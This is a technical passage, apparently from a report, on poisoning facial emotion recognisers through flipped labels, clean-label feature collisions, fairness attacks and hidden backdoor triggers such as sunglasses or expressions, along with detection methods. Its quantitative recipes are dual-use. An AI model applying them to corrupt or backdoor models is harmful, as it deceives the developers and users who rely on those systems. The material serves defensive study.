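But wrong labels on obvious cases may affect a real classifier more than wrong labels near the boundary. Under the cross-entropy loss, a wrong label pushes the fear score down almost twice as hard when the model gives the face a 0.95 probability of fear as when the face is at the boundary. So which label flips do the most damage depends on the learning algorithm and how long it trains.

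Experiments on older classifiers confirm that it can matter which labels are flipped. Goldblum and colleagues report that Biggio and co-authors compared random flips with deliberately chosen ones on support vector machines in 2011. The chosen flips could do damage even when the training method was designed to resist bad labels. Support vector machines place their boundary according to a few nearby examples, so the result may not carry over to a deep face encoder.

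### Flips confined to one group

An attacker may want the recogniser to fail only for certain people. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines this kind of label flipping with a filter that marks which training examples belong to the targeted subpopulation. The attacker changes the labels of only the marked examples.

Suppose 30 of the 281 fear images in RAF-DB show women over 60 (the 30 is invented). Relabelling 12 of them as surprise affects 4.3% of the fear class and 0.1% of the training set. If the classifier can recognise women over 60 from the image, it in effect has a separate boundary for them, which moves to 0.83. If it cannot, the 12 wrong labels act like an attack on the whole fear class, and the boundary moves only to 0.52.

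Networks can learn to recognise such groups without group labels. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict one facial attribute, and it reached 80% accuracy. They then compared its predictions across groups defined by other attributes, such as sex or blond hair. In each group that the network could learn to recognise, the proportions of its predictions were close to those of the true labels. Nakkiran and Bansal did not poison the labels, but the same tendency would make errors in one group's labels reappear mainly in that group's predictions.

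Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested group attacks in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, though not on emotion recognition. They defined subgroups by annotations or by clustering images with similar features, and added mislabelled examples to the training data. On the face dataset UTKFace, 29 added examples raised the error in one subgroup by 50%. On CIFAR-10, 126 examples raised the error rate in a subgroup to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to the clean model's. The attacker could not see the training set but had similar data, as someone with access to public face collections would.

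An attack can also aim at the gap between groups. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, measured the gap partly with a ratio called disparate impact:

$$D = \frac{\text{share of the disadvantaged group given the favourable answer}}{\text{share of the advantaged group given the favourable answer}}$$

Under a common rule in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' rates is a warning sign. If an interview tool labelled 36% of one group's faces "happy" and 50% of another's, the ratio would be 0.72.

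Solans and colleagues started from examples with flipped labels, adjusted the other values step by step to widen the gap between groups, and added the results to the training data. They tried this on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a set of records on 6,167 offenders that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. The attack widened the gap with a fairly modest loss of accuracy. A standard attack designed only to cause errors affected fairness much less.

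The attack also worked when Solans and colleagues developed it against a substitute for the real model, but in that setting it became erratic and visibly reduced accuracy once poisoned examples exceeded about 20%. It transferred well to several other simple models and less well to decision trees and random forests. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) introduced two more attacks, one of which lets the attacker control the trade-off between accuracy and unfairness. COMPAS consists of tables of personal records, not images, so these results show that the goal is feasible but don't give a poisoning rate for a face recogniser.

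Mislabelling need not be malicious to bias the model. Solans and colleagues point out that annotators could systematically mislabel people of a certain skin colour, which would have a similar effect.

### Valence and arousal scores

Systems that predict valence or arousal have no boundary between emotions to move, but wrong scores shift their predictions. If training minimises the squared error, an ideal learner predicts the average score for faces of a given appearance. Let that average be $m$, and let an attacker add $d$ to a randomly chosen fraction $e$ of the scores. The new average is

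$$(1-e)\,m + e\,(m+d) = m + e\,d$$

On a scale from −1 to 1, lowering 10% of the valence scores in the training data by 0.5 lowers the predicted valence of every face by 0.05. An attacker can cause a larger shift by concentrating on one kind of face. If the attacker lowers 40% of the scores for older men's neutral faces by 0.5, predictions for those faces fall by 0.20, provided the model can distinguish them from other faces. Multiplying the fraction of scores changed by the size of the change overstates the shift when some scores are too close to the end of the scale to move by the full amount.

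The effect is proportional to both $e$ and $d$, so even a small attack has some effect. Training on the absolute error instead would make the learner predict the median, which usually moves less when a minority of scores change by a large amount.

Correlation, a common measure for these systems, may not reveal the attack at all, because it stays the same when every prediction shifts by the same amount. A better check is the average signed error (the prediction minus the trusted score) for each emotion and each demographic group. Goldblum and colleagues mention that attackers have altered target values to strengthen poisoning of other regression models, but none of the studies discussed here includes such an experiment on faces.

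### Flipped labels in emotion data

*Explainable Data Poison Attacks on Human Emotion Evaluation Systems* (Zhang, Umar and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed label-flipping results on anything called emotion data. Its data are brain-wave (electroencephalogram, or EEG) recordings from 17 people. Each example had 25 measurements, from five electrodes and five frequency bands. The labels were not emotions in the usual sense but four levels of risk that a person might pose to an employer, from "normal" to "high risk".

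Zhang and colleagues trained six classifiers on 80% of the data, tested them on the rest, and tried two attacks. The first changed other labels to "high risk". The second moved each label to the next level and changed "high risk" to "low risk". The table gives accuracy with 25% and with 50% of the training labels wrong.

| Classifier | Clean | All to high risk, 25% | All to high risk, 50% | Next level, 25% | Next level, 50% |
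|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 99.7% | 73.9% | 50.3% | 76.5% | 57.7% |
| Extra Trees | 99.4% | 73.6% | 49.7% | 78.4% | 60.3% |
| Random forest | 91.0% | 61.0% | 34.5% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| XGBoost | 85.5% | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.2% | 54.2% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 80.7% | 57.4% | 41.6% | 68.4% | 50.0% |
| Small neural network | 76.1% | 42.3% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 34.8% |

The first attack appears to have erased whole classes. The four classes were of similar size, so 25% of the labels is about one class. If a perfect classifier lost one class completely to "high risk", its accuracy would be about 75%. Its precision (the share of its answers for a class that are correct), averaged over the four classes, would be 62.5%. AdaBoost had 73.9% accuracy and 61.7% precision. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the other three classes, a classifier that reproduced them would have had similar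 accuracy but a precision near 88%. With 50% of the labels poisoned, the figures fit the loss of two classes. The result is therefore better evidence about the loss of a whole class than about scattered errors.

Under the second attack, with 25% of labels wrong, AdaBoost's accuracy was close to the share of correct labels, as would be expected if it had memorised them. An ideal learner would have lost almost no accuracy, since the right label was still the most common one. The random forest lost 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for AdaBoost, and ended up more accurate. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that AdaBoost resisted poisoning best. The small neural network fell from 76.1% to 43.6% with only 5% of labels wrong, under either attack. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this steep drop, and unstable training may have contributed as much as the flipped labels.

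The group's shorter paper on EEG should not count as a second confirmation, because Zhang and colleagues report exactly the same figures for AdaBoost and the random forest in that paper as they do for the second attack here.

A limited search of research papers found no study that attacks a facial emotion recogniser by flipping labels from one emotion to another in RAF-DB, FER2013, AffectNet or a similar dataset. Researchers have added artificial label noise to facial emotion data, but mostly to measure how well training methods tolerate errors, not what an attacker could achieve. The figure of 112 images is therefore a calculation, and the true number could be higher or lower. A developer can measure it by flipping fear labels in a private copy of the training set, retraining several times and recording recall for fear.

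### What appears in the confusion matrix

Each cell in a confusion matrix counts the test images that show the row's emotion and that the model classified as the column's emotion. Changing training labels from fear to surprise should mainly affect the two rows below. The row totals match the RAF-DB test set, but the other figures are invented, on the assumption that the poisoned model misreads 40% of the fear faces it used to get right.

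| True emotion and model | Predicted fear | Predicted surprise | Predicted other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, clean model | 48 | 12 | 14 |
| Fear, poisoned model | 29 | 31 | 14 |
| Surprise, clean model | 6 | 290 | 33 |
| Surprise, poisoned model | 2 | 294 | 33 |

Recall for fear falls from 65% to 39%, while overall accuracy falls by only 0.5 points. The classifier labels more fear faces as "surprise" and fewer surprise faces as "fear", and the rest of the confusion matrix barely changes. Random flips would instead add a few errors to many cells. In Khan and Abusaqer's random-flip tests, accuracy and macro F1 fell by nearly the same amount, which suggests that the damage was spread across classes. An attack that turns every emotion into one label would concentrate errors in a single column.

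Recognisers trained on clean data and honest annotators also confuse fear with surprise, so a lopsided pair of cells in the confusion matrix does not prove an attack. A more useful check is to compare the recogniser with the same model trained on an earlier, trusted version of the data, preferably over several runs. With 74 fear images in the test set, chance can move measured recall by about 11 points either way, so a fall of 26 points deserves investigation but a fall of 5 does not.

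An attack on one demographic group may leave the overall confusion matrix looking normal. In the invented example of older women, only about eight of the 74 fear images in the test set would show older women, so misreading three more of those images would barely change the overall matrix. The developer needs a separate matrix for each group, with enough test images of each emotion to make it meaningful.

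The test labels must also come from a source the attacker couldn't reach. If a developer splits the data into training and test sets after the attack, some fear faces in the test set will be labeled "surprise". When the poisoned model classifies them as "surprise", those errors appear in the matrix as correct answers.

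## Altered images whose labels still look right

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker makes small changes to a training image's pixels that people overlook but that greatly change the features the encoder computes. The label still fits the picture, so annotators who check it will accept it. Collecting several votes per face, which limits label flipping, therefore doesn't catch the poisoned image. File hashes don't help either if the attacker altered the image before the dataset's maintainer first stored it.

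### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues described the basic method in 2018. The attacker starts with two photographs. The target is the picture that the finished model should misread, and it never enters the training set. The base is an ordinary picture from the class whose label the attacker wants the target to receive. The attacker alters the base until it becomes the poison:

$$x_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

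Here $f(x)$ is the encoder's feature vector for image $x$, $t$ is the target and $b$ is the base. The first term is small when the poison's features match the target's, and the second is small when its pixels match the base's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the poison looking more like the base but leaves its features further from the target's.

Suppose an attacker wants a recogniser to classify one particular photograph of a man's angry face (the target) as neutral. The attacker takes a neutral photograph of him or someone else (the base) and alters it so that people still see a neutral face and label it "neutral", but the encoder gives it nearly the same features as the target. Training on the altered base makes the classifier associate those features with "neutral", so it later labels the target "neutral" too. The attacker doesn't have to alter the target, whereas a clean-label backdoor would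 require adding a trigger to it.

The classifier's arithmetic explains why similar features are enough. Let $m$ be the poison's neutral score minus its anger score, and let $d$ be the distance between the features of the two images. For the target, the same difference in scores is at least

$$m - \|w_{\text{neutral}} - w_{\text{anger}}\|\, d$$

If this is positive, the classifier scores "neutral" above "anger" for the target too. If $d$ is zero, the classifier must give both images the same label, whatever weights it has learned.

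The attack targets one photograph. Whether it would also affect a new video frame of the same man depends on how close that frame's features are to the photograph's. Shafahi and colleagues mention that face recognition could be attacked this way, but their experiments used images of animals and vehicles.

### One poison or fifty

In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues froze the weights of their encoder, InceptionV3, which had already been trained on general photographs. They trained only a new last layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 images of each. Adding one poison image made the classifier misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Clean accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

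The setup partly explains the perfect success rate. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights per class and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every label exactly, including the poison's. For several classes, Shafahi and colleagues expect the same result as long as the number of images doesn't exceed the number of features times the number of classes. With seven emotions and the 2,000 features per face that Li and colleagues used, the limit is 14,000 images. RAF-DB's 12,271 training images are within that limit, but the 283,901 images in the seven-class portion of AffectNet far exceed it. An attack on AffectNet might still work, but the classifier wouldn't be guaranteed to fit the poison.

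A single poison image failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a small, already trained network on CIFAR-10. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of the base class, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this separation, the team made many poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog. Attacks on aeroplanes succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% for those the clean network classified with the least confidence.

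Blending may work less well on expressions. A bird at 30% opacity is often hard to notice in a tiny picture of a dog, but aligned face crops have their eyes and mouths in the same places. A faint angry face could therefore make a neutral one look angry, and an annotator might then label it "anger".

### Poisons for an unknown network

An attacker needs the encoder to make a feature collision, because two encoders can give the same pair of faces very different features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relaxed this requirement. They placed several poisons around the target, so that its features were a weighted average of theirs:

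$$f(t) = \sum_j c_j\, f(x_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

The classifier's scores are linear in the features, so the gap between the target's neutral and anger scores is the same weighted average of the poisons' gaps. If every poison scores higher for "neutral" than for "anger", the target must too. The poisons can be some distance from the target, which leaves more room for error when the attacker has to guess the encoder.

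Zhu and colleagues used a set of substitute networks to alter five ship images, then tested whether training on them would make other networks classify a chosen frog image as a ship. With frozen encoders, the attack's success rate was close to or above 50% for most networks, while the success rate of feature collision never exceeded 50%. The five images made up 1% of the 500 training images but 10% of the ship class.

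The attack almost never worked when all layers were retrained. Placing the poisons around the target in the feature spaces of several layers raised the success rate above 60% when the victim network's design was among the substitute networks, but the poisons still transferred poorly to a network with a very different design. *MetaPoison* (2020) later reported the first successful clean-label attack on networks trained from scratch. A private encoder or full retraining therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. These experiments are several years old, so their success rates may not hold for current face encoders.

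Researchers have also made such poisons from photographs of faces. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) shows examples based on CelebA portraits, but they were meant to reveal which images a model had trained on.

### Damage to whole classes

Some attackers want a model to fail on many images instead of one. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a trained model misclassify them. They changed each pixel value in the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, kept the true labels and trained new networks on the result. One network's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.6% to 6.3%, worse than random guessing.

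Their explanation is that the changes add features of another class. When they altered images of dogs so that a trained network classified them as cats, but kept the label "dog", a new network trained on those images learned to connect cat features with that label and classified ordinary cats as dogs. If a facial expression recogniser's whole training set were altered in this way, fear images with added features of surprise would make it classify surprised faces as fearful. Relabelling fear images as surprise instead makes a model classify fearful faces as surprised.

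Fowl and colleagues also tested identity recognition on WebFace, a face dataset, altering only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. The recogniser's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. An earlier method, unlearnable examples, reduced it to 16%.

The damage largely disappears when the training set also contains clean images of the same classes. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when Fowl and colleagues left part of the training set clean.

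| Share of training set left clean | Trained on the clean part only | Trained on clean and altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 93.9% | 93.7% |

Adding the altered images even helped slightly when few clean ones were available. To ruin recall for fear this way, an attacker would probably have to alter nearly every fear image. Someone who uploads photographs for scrapers to find couldn't do that, but someone who repackages RAF-DB for download would need to alter only 281 training images.

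Attackers who also control labels can damage one class with fewer images. Zhao and Lao, in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, retrained a network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images after altering half of them. They labeled the altered trucks "airplane" and left the other labels correct. Accuracy on trucks fell by 51 points, while no other class lost more than about 5. Mislabeling the trucks without altering any pixels lowered it by only 8 points. The result shows that testing label flipping alone can understate what an insider could do, although this isn't clean-label poisoning and an annotator could catch the false labels.

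Zhao and Lao also retrained a large image classifier on a single altered image with a false label. The classifier's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 6.7%, and it assigned most test images to the attacker's chosen class. An app that updates its model after each user correction without mixing in trusted images would risk similar damage.

### Which findings should carry over to emotion

None of the studies discussed here tests clean-label poisoning on emotion labels, so its effect on them can only be inferred. The frozen-encoder result seems the most likely to carry over, because it depends on the geometry of a linear classifier, which is the same for dogs and faces, and because developers with small emotion datasets often reuse an encoder.

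Some target faces should be easier to attack because emotions overlap. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier has to change less to misclassify an image near the decision boundary. A mildly angry face may already be close to "neutral". Clean recognisers also misclassify such faces, so a fair test would use only targets that several of them classify correctly.

An encoder first trained to recognise people may give two photographs of one person similar features even when the expressions differ. A neutral photograph of the target person would then be a convenient base for the poison, which might also affect other angry photographs of that person. But if the training data already include correctly labelled angry photographs of that person, the classifier has to fit those as well as the poison, which may keep its decision boundary from shifting. Testing this would require a dataset with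 several expressions per person and separate results for people who do and do not appear in the training data.

### Photographs altered to protect their owners

Tools such as Fawkes alter photographs to poison the models trained on them and so protect the people pictured. According to *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services* (2025), face recognition models trained on such photographs will fail to learn anything meaningful from them. Unlearnable examples serve the same purpose with an added pattern that makes each image very easy to fit. The network learns to connect this pattern with the person's name, so it performs poorly on clean photographs, which lack it.

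*Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) found that ordinary image processing can undo this protection. The researchers placed the faces of 25 people in larger scenes, added the protective pattern, and then cropped and resized the faces as a recogniser would. The table gives the accuracy of identity recognisers trained on the resulting images. Random guessing would score about 4%.

| Protection | Cropped and resized | Compressed as JPEG first |
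|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| Original method, whole image | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Original method, face only | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Oh and colleagues' method | 6.8% | 20.8% |

In a separate test on uncropped, full-size faces, the original method reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 7.4%. Cropping removes the part of the pattern outside the face, and resizing smooths away fine detail. Oh and colleagues put most of the change into coarser patterns that survive both steps. Emotion recognisers also crop and resize faces, which would probably weaken many poisoned images that an attacker leaves on the web. These steps offer less protection when the attacker can alter faces that have already been cropped for a packaged dataset.

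Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make a more general objection to self-protection. A person alters a photograph once, but the company that scrapes it can keep it and try every later model on it. In their tests, the April 2021 version of Fawkes made one face encoder misidentify protected users every time but failed against MagFace, a newer encoder. LowKey, another tool, worked against MagFace but failed against a version of the image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. A company can also run the public tool on other photographs and train an encoder to ignore the changes, without waiting for better models.

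Switching to a better tool doesn't restore the lost protection. When users altered half their photographs with the original Fawkes and half with the updated version, the recogniser misidentified them only 6% of the time. Even one unaltered photograph online greatly weakened the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used curated, aligned photographs and protected one user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice, but their argument about timing doesn't depend on those conditions. They conclude that people need legal protection instead of tools that alter photographs.

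The 2026 results don't overturn that conclusion. Oh and colleagues assume the company trains its recogniser from scratch, whereas Radiya-Dixit and colleagues assume it starts from a pretrained encoder, as many developers of emotion classifiers do. Other recent work concerns photographs shown to a model that is already trained. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) argues that small perturbations can't reliably protect a face even then. In *Machine Pareidolia*, Le and Woo (2026) disguise a person's identity by editing their visible expression, but the method isn't meant to corrupt training.

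A limited search of research papers found no method for making expressions unlearnable. The closest was AdverFacial, cited in *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation* (2024), a perturbation meant to stop photographs from revealing micro-expressions. Such a method may do little for one person, because an emotion recogniser can learn anger from thousands of other people, whereas a face recogniser learns what a person looks like from that person's photographs. Fowl and colleagues' results on mixed data suggest that one person's altered photographs would neither stop the model from learning anger nor do it much harm. Someone who wants to hide an emotion would have to alter the photograph given to the trained model, as Baia and colleagues did with filters.

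The timing argument is less reassuring to a developer facing a malicious attacker, because the attacker needs to fool only one product for as long as it stays in use. But the developer still acts after the attacker and can retrain on the same data with a different encoder.

### How the attack shows

Clean accuracy and the confusion matrix will rarely reveal an attack on one photograph, which probably isn't in the test set. The first evidence may be a complaint that the product keeps classifying someone's angry face as neutral. The developer can then compute the face's features and look for training images labelled "neutral" whose features are unusually close, especially if the images look quite different to a person. Shafahi and colleagues treated a poison as close enough to its target when the two were no further apart than the closest pair of training images.

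If no one has complained, the developer can search the whole training set for images whose nearest neighbours in feature space mostly have another label. A model trained on trusted data can help because it will often give a poisoned image the target's label instead of the annotators' label. Ambiguous expressions will produce many matches that aren't poisoned, so reviewers can use the search only to decide which images to check first. The search can also miss the attack by Zhu and colleagues, whose poisoned images surround the target in feature space without being near-duplicates of it.

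Retraining with augmentation, meaning random changes such as crops, blur or compression, can also help detect poisoning. If an error disappears when the training images are slightly blurred, it may have depended on fine pixel patterns. The data may still be poisoned if the error remains, since some poisons survive augmentation. Fowl and colleagues tried five common kinds of augmentation against their poisons, and accuracy never rose above 16%, compared with 94.6% for clean training. Their poisoned networks also fit the altered training images almost perfectly but misread the original versions. A large gap between training accuracy and accuracy on trusted photographs is therefore worth investigating, although ordinary overfitting and differences between datasets also cause such gaps.

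The developer can also repeat the analysis with an encoder of a different design, trained on different data. A poison made for the first encoder may no longer be close to its target in the second, whereas a truly ambiguous face is more likely to stay near the boundary in both. If the suspicious error also disappears after retraining with the second encoder, the developer should trace where the matching training images came from. Even two clean encoders will disagree about some faces, so the developer first needs to measure how often they disagree on trusted photographs of the same emotions.

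## Hidden triggers in training images and in pretrained face encoders

Feature collision makes a model misclassify one photograph, whereas a backdoor makes it misclassify any face that carries the trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses.

### How a network learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker adds frightened, angry and neutral faces to the training data, all wearing the same sunglasses and all labelled "happiness". The faces have little else in common, so the sunglasses are the easiest way to predict their label. Let $u$ be a feature that equals 1 when the sunglasses are present and 0 when they are absent. The classifier's score for emotion $k$ is then

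$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k + v_k u$$

where $v_k$ is the weight that links the sunglasses to that emotion. On a face without them, $u$ is 0 and the last term disappears. The weight $v_{\text{happiness}}$ can therefore grow very large without changing a single answer on untampered faces, which is why clean accuracy barely moves.

As before, each training step changes a score in proportion to $q_k - p_k$. If the model gives a frightened face in sunglasses, labelled happy, a 0.02 probability of happiness, the step raises $v_{\text{happiness}}$ in proportion to 0.98. Every poisoned face raises this weight. Their effects on the other weights partly cancel out because the faces differ, and thousands of correctly labelled faces counteract them. After training, adding sunglasses changes the model's answer for any face whose happiness score is below the leading emotion's score by less than $v_{\text{happiness}}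 - v_{\text{leading}}$.

Training can create a feature reserved for sunglasses, which no real encoder starts with, or combine existing features to the same effect. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) describes this process as minimising the sum of two losses, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned ones. In the paper's face recognition experiments, the learning rates that fitted the clean images well also produced a working backdoor. Tuning a model for clean accuracy therefore does not protect it from the backdoor.

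The same arithmetic explains why clean-label backdoors are harder to create. If a face in sunglasses really is happy and the model already gives happiness a probability of 0.95, a training step raises $v_{\text{happiness}}$ in proportion to only 0.05, about a twentieth of the increase from the mislabelled frightened face. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that image classifiers in general are unlikely to learn a weak trigger when they can rely on an image's natural features. In its tests, two strong clean-label methods had average attack success rates of only 11% and 15% when extended from one target class to several. The paper's own method generates triggers that are stronger than the natural features. By this reasoning, fear should be an easier target class than happiness because its natural features are harder for recognisers to learn, but nobody appears to have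 tested this on emotion data.

### Counting successes correctly

An attack success rate should leave out test images that already belong to the target class. If the attacker's target is $t$, the rate is

$$A = \frac{\text{triggered images from other classes that the model labels } t}{\text{all triggered images from other classes}}$$

Many papers count every triggered image when calculating an attack's success rate, including images that already belong to the target class. Wenger and colleagues, for example, report a 10% success rate for models that nobody had poisoned. They made each of ten volunteers the target in turn, so about a tenth of the test photographs showed the target person, and the model classified those correctly.

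The error can be much larger in emotion recognition because the classes are so uneven. The RAF-DB test set has 1,185 happy faces and 1,883 others. Suppose a trigger meant to produce the label "happiness" has no effect, and a clean model gives that label to 90% of the happy faces and 5% of the others. Counting all the images gives an attack success rate of 38%, while correctly counting only the others gives 5%.

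The remaining 5% is the clean model's error rate, which the evaluator should measure on faces that carry the trigger. Sunglasses hide the eyes, so they may bias even a clean model towards some emotion.

### Glasses drawn on photographs

The first results for faces come from identity recognition, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, which used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The attack added a few extra faces with drawn-on glasses to the training set, all labeled as one person. With medium-sized glasses, 57 such images were enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for the unpoisoned model. Other pairs of glasses never triggered the backdoor.

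The 57 images were about 0.01% of the collection, which understates how much poisoning the attack required. Each person had an average of roughly 470 frames, so 57 more could be a tenth of the images under the target's name. Training also drew the same number of frames for every person, which gave small classes as much weight as large ones. If added to the RAF-DB training set, 57 images would make up 17% of the fear class but only 1.2% of the happiness class.

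The trigger can be much fainter in the training images than when the attack is used. When the researchers drew purple sunglasses at 20% opacity, which people find hard to notice, 57 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time on faces with fully visible sunglasses. Thin black frames succeeded only 7% of the time at the largest size. The researchers suggest that the purple lenses worked better because they change a larger area around the eyes.

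*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the sunglasses backdoor with 100% attack success and 97.8% accuracy on clean images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an attack on software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Poisoning 1% of the training data gave over 90% success, but the attacker also controlled the training.

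### Real objects on ten volunteers

Digitally adding glasses to a photograph is easier than making real glasses work as a trigger in front of a camera. Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects, and collected 3,205 images. They then adapted pretrained face recognisers to identify the volunteers. Poisoned photographs made up 25% of the whole training set. The table gives the results for one network, VGG16, averaged over the ten possible target people.

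| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 98% | 100% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 98% |
| Bandana | 100% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 92% | 69% |

These rates count photographs of the target person as successes, but that matters little near 100%.

Earrings failed as triggers because of where people wear them. Tattoos of about the same size worked. Heat maps showed that the face influenced the model's output most and that the edges had little influence. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, their success rate rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off the face lowered its rate from 98% to 72%.

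An emotion recogniser usually receives a tight crop of the face, so earrings would probably work even less well as triggers. Objects near the brows or mouth might work better, since expressions depend on those areas. But an object covering the mouth also hides much of the expression, so even a clean recogniser would make more mistakes.

A poisoning rate of 25% is far beyond what most outsiders could achieve, so Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker. They added images of 65 public figures to those of their ten volunteers and let the attacker contribute only images of the volunteers. The attacker poisoned a quarter of those contributed images and labeled each poisoned one as the same public figure. Sunglasses, bandanas and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, dot stickers 85% and white tape 68%. In another test, the training set was poisoned with digitally drawn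 sunglasses and bandanas, and real ones triggered the backdoor about as well as drawn ones. An attacker can therefore use a real object as a trigger without photographing anyone wearing it.

Poisoned photographs of this kind have false labels, and a reviewer may notice twenty people in the same bandana, all labeled with one name. In an emotion dataset the pattern would be less obvious, because thousands of people share each label and many wear glasses. A reviewer would have to check each face's expression against its label.

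### Triggers that never appear in the training set

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that removes both of these clues by keeping the labels correct and leaving the object out of the poisoned images. The attack makes small pixel changes to photographs of the target person, so that training on them has an effect similar to training on mislabelled pictures of the attacker wearing the object. The model can then identify the attacker as the target when the attacker puts on the object. The dataset had 21,238 images of ten volunteers with seven accessories.

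The attack's success depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. With sunglasses as the trigger and 10% of the target person's images altered, the best method succeeded 25% to 99% of the time across six pairs of people. Doubling the permitted change in pixel values raised the range to 95% to 100% but made the alterations easier to see. No accessory was reliably best. At the smaller pixel limit, a sticker never worked for one pair and worked 65% of the time for another, while a fake beard worked 71% and 98% of the time.

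Dao and colleagues suggest that a trigger works better when it hides the attacker's distinctive features or resembles something already common in the target's photographs. Some targets already wore eyeglasses in a few training images, and removing those images made the model much less susceptible to the sunglasses trigger. Web photographs of emotions could contain similar patterns. If most people in sunglasses are smiling, a recogniser may link sunglasses to happiness even without an attack, and a poisoner would only need to strengthen that link.

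Dao and colleagues also measured accidental activations, which are among the few outward signs of a backdoor. The attack was meant to work for only one person, but when other volunteers wore the trigger, the model misclassified them as the target 12.5% of the time with the fake beard and 13.9% with the sunglasses. Objects resembling the beard set off the backdoor for the intended person 50.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for objects resembling the sunglasses. The researchers attribute this gap to their choice of look-alikes.

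In an emotion product, accidental activations might appear as complaints from people with similar glasses or beards who all get the same wrong emotion, so support staff should record what a person was wearing as well as the disputed label. A lack of such complaints is weak evidence of safety, because a modified version of the attack reduced mistakes on other volunteers to between 2.5% and 3.9% without becoming less effective.

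### When an expression is the trigger

Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, tested whether a facial expression could serve as a trigger for face recognition. Border checks require travellers to remove hats and glasses, but usually allow them to move their eyebrows. The researchers trained a recogniser on photographs of ten people from CelebA without the chosen expression, such as a smile. They then added photographs of all ten showing that expression, labelled with one person's name.

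The two poisoning rates in the table appear to be shares of the target person's class, since each person had about 20 ordinary training images and the poisoned set had 20 in total.

| Expression | Clean accuracy, 33% poisoned | Attack success, 33% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 50% poisoned | Attack success, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 94% | 70% | 94% | 90% |
| Arched eyebrows | 87% | 40% | 86% | 70% |
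| Narrowed eyes | 96% | 70% | 94% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 96% | 30% | 96% | 80% |

Each success rate comes from ten test images. Nine successes out of ten fit a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the ranking of the four expressions means little. The experiment does show that a facial movement can act as a trigger when the attacker supplies a large share of a class's training images.

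Sarkar and colleagues also used filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app, to add a smile, change a person's apparent age or apply makeup. The backdoor made the model confuse one particular person with another. The smile filter succeeded 82% of the time at a 10% poisoning rate and 89% at 15%, with accuracy on clean images just above 90%. The filter changes about 78% of an image's pixels, but the result looks like an ordinary edited selfie. Detectors designed for small, fixed patches are poorly suited to such triggers. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image is blended with others, detected none of the filtered faces and at most 30% of the faces with natural expressions.

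These results do not carry over directly to emotion recognition. A smile does not indicate who a person is, so a face recogniser can learn an arbitrary rule about smiles with little loss of accuracy. An emotion recogniser relies on smiles to classify expressions, and its training set already contains thousands of correctly labelled smiles that would conflict with such a rule.

Suppose $n$ poisoned images carry a trigger and the attacker's label, while $c$ clean images show the same feature with other labels. An ideal learner that could not tell the two groups apart would give the attacker's label a probability of

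$$\frac{n}{n+c}$$

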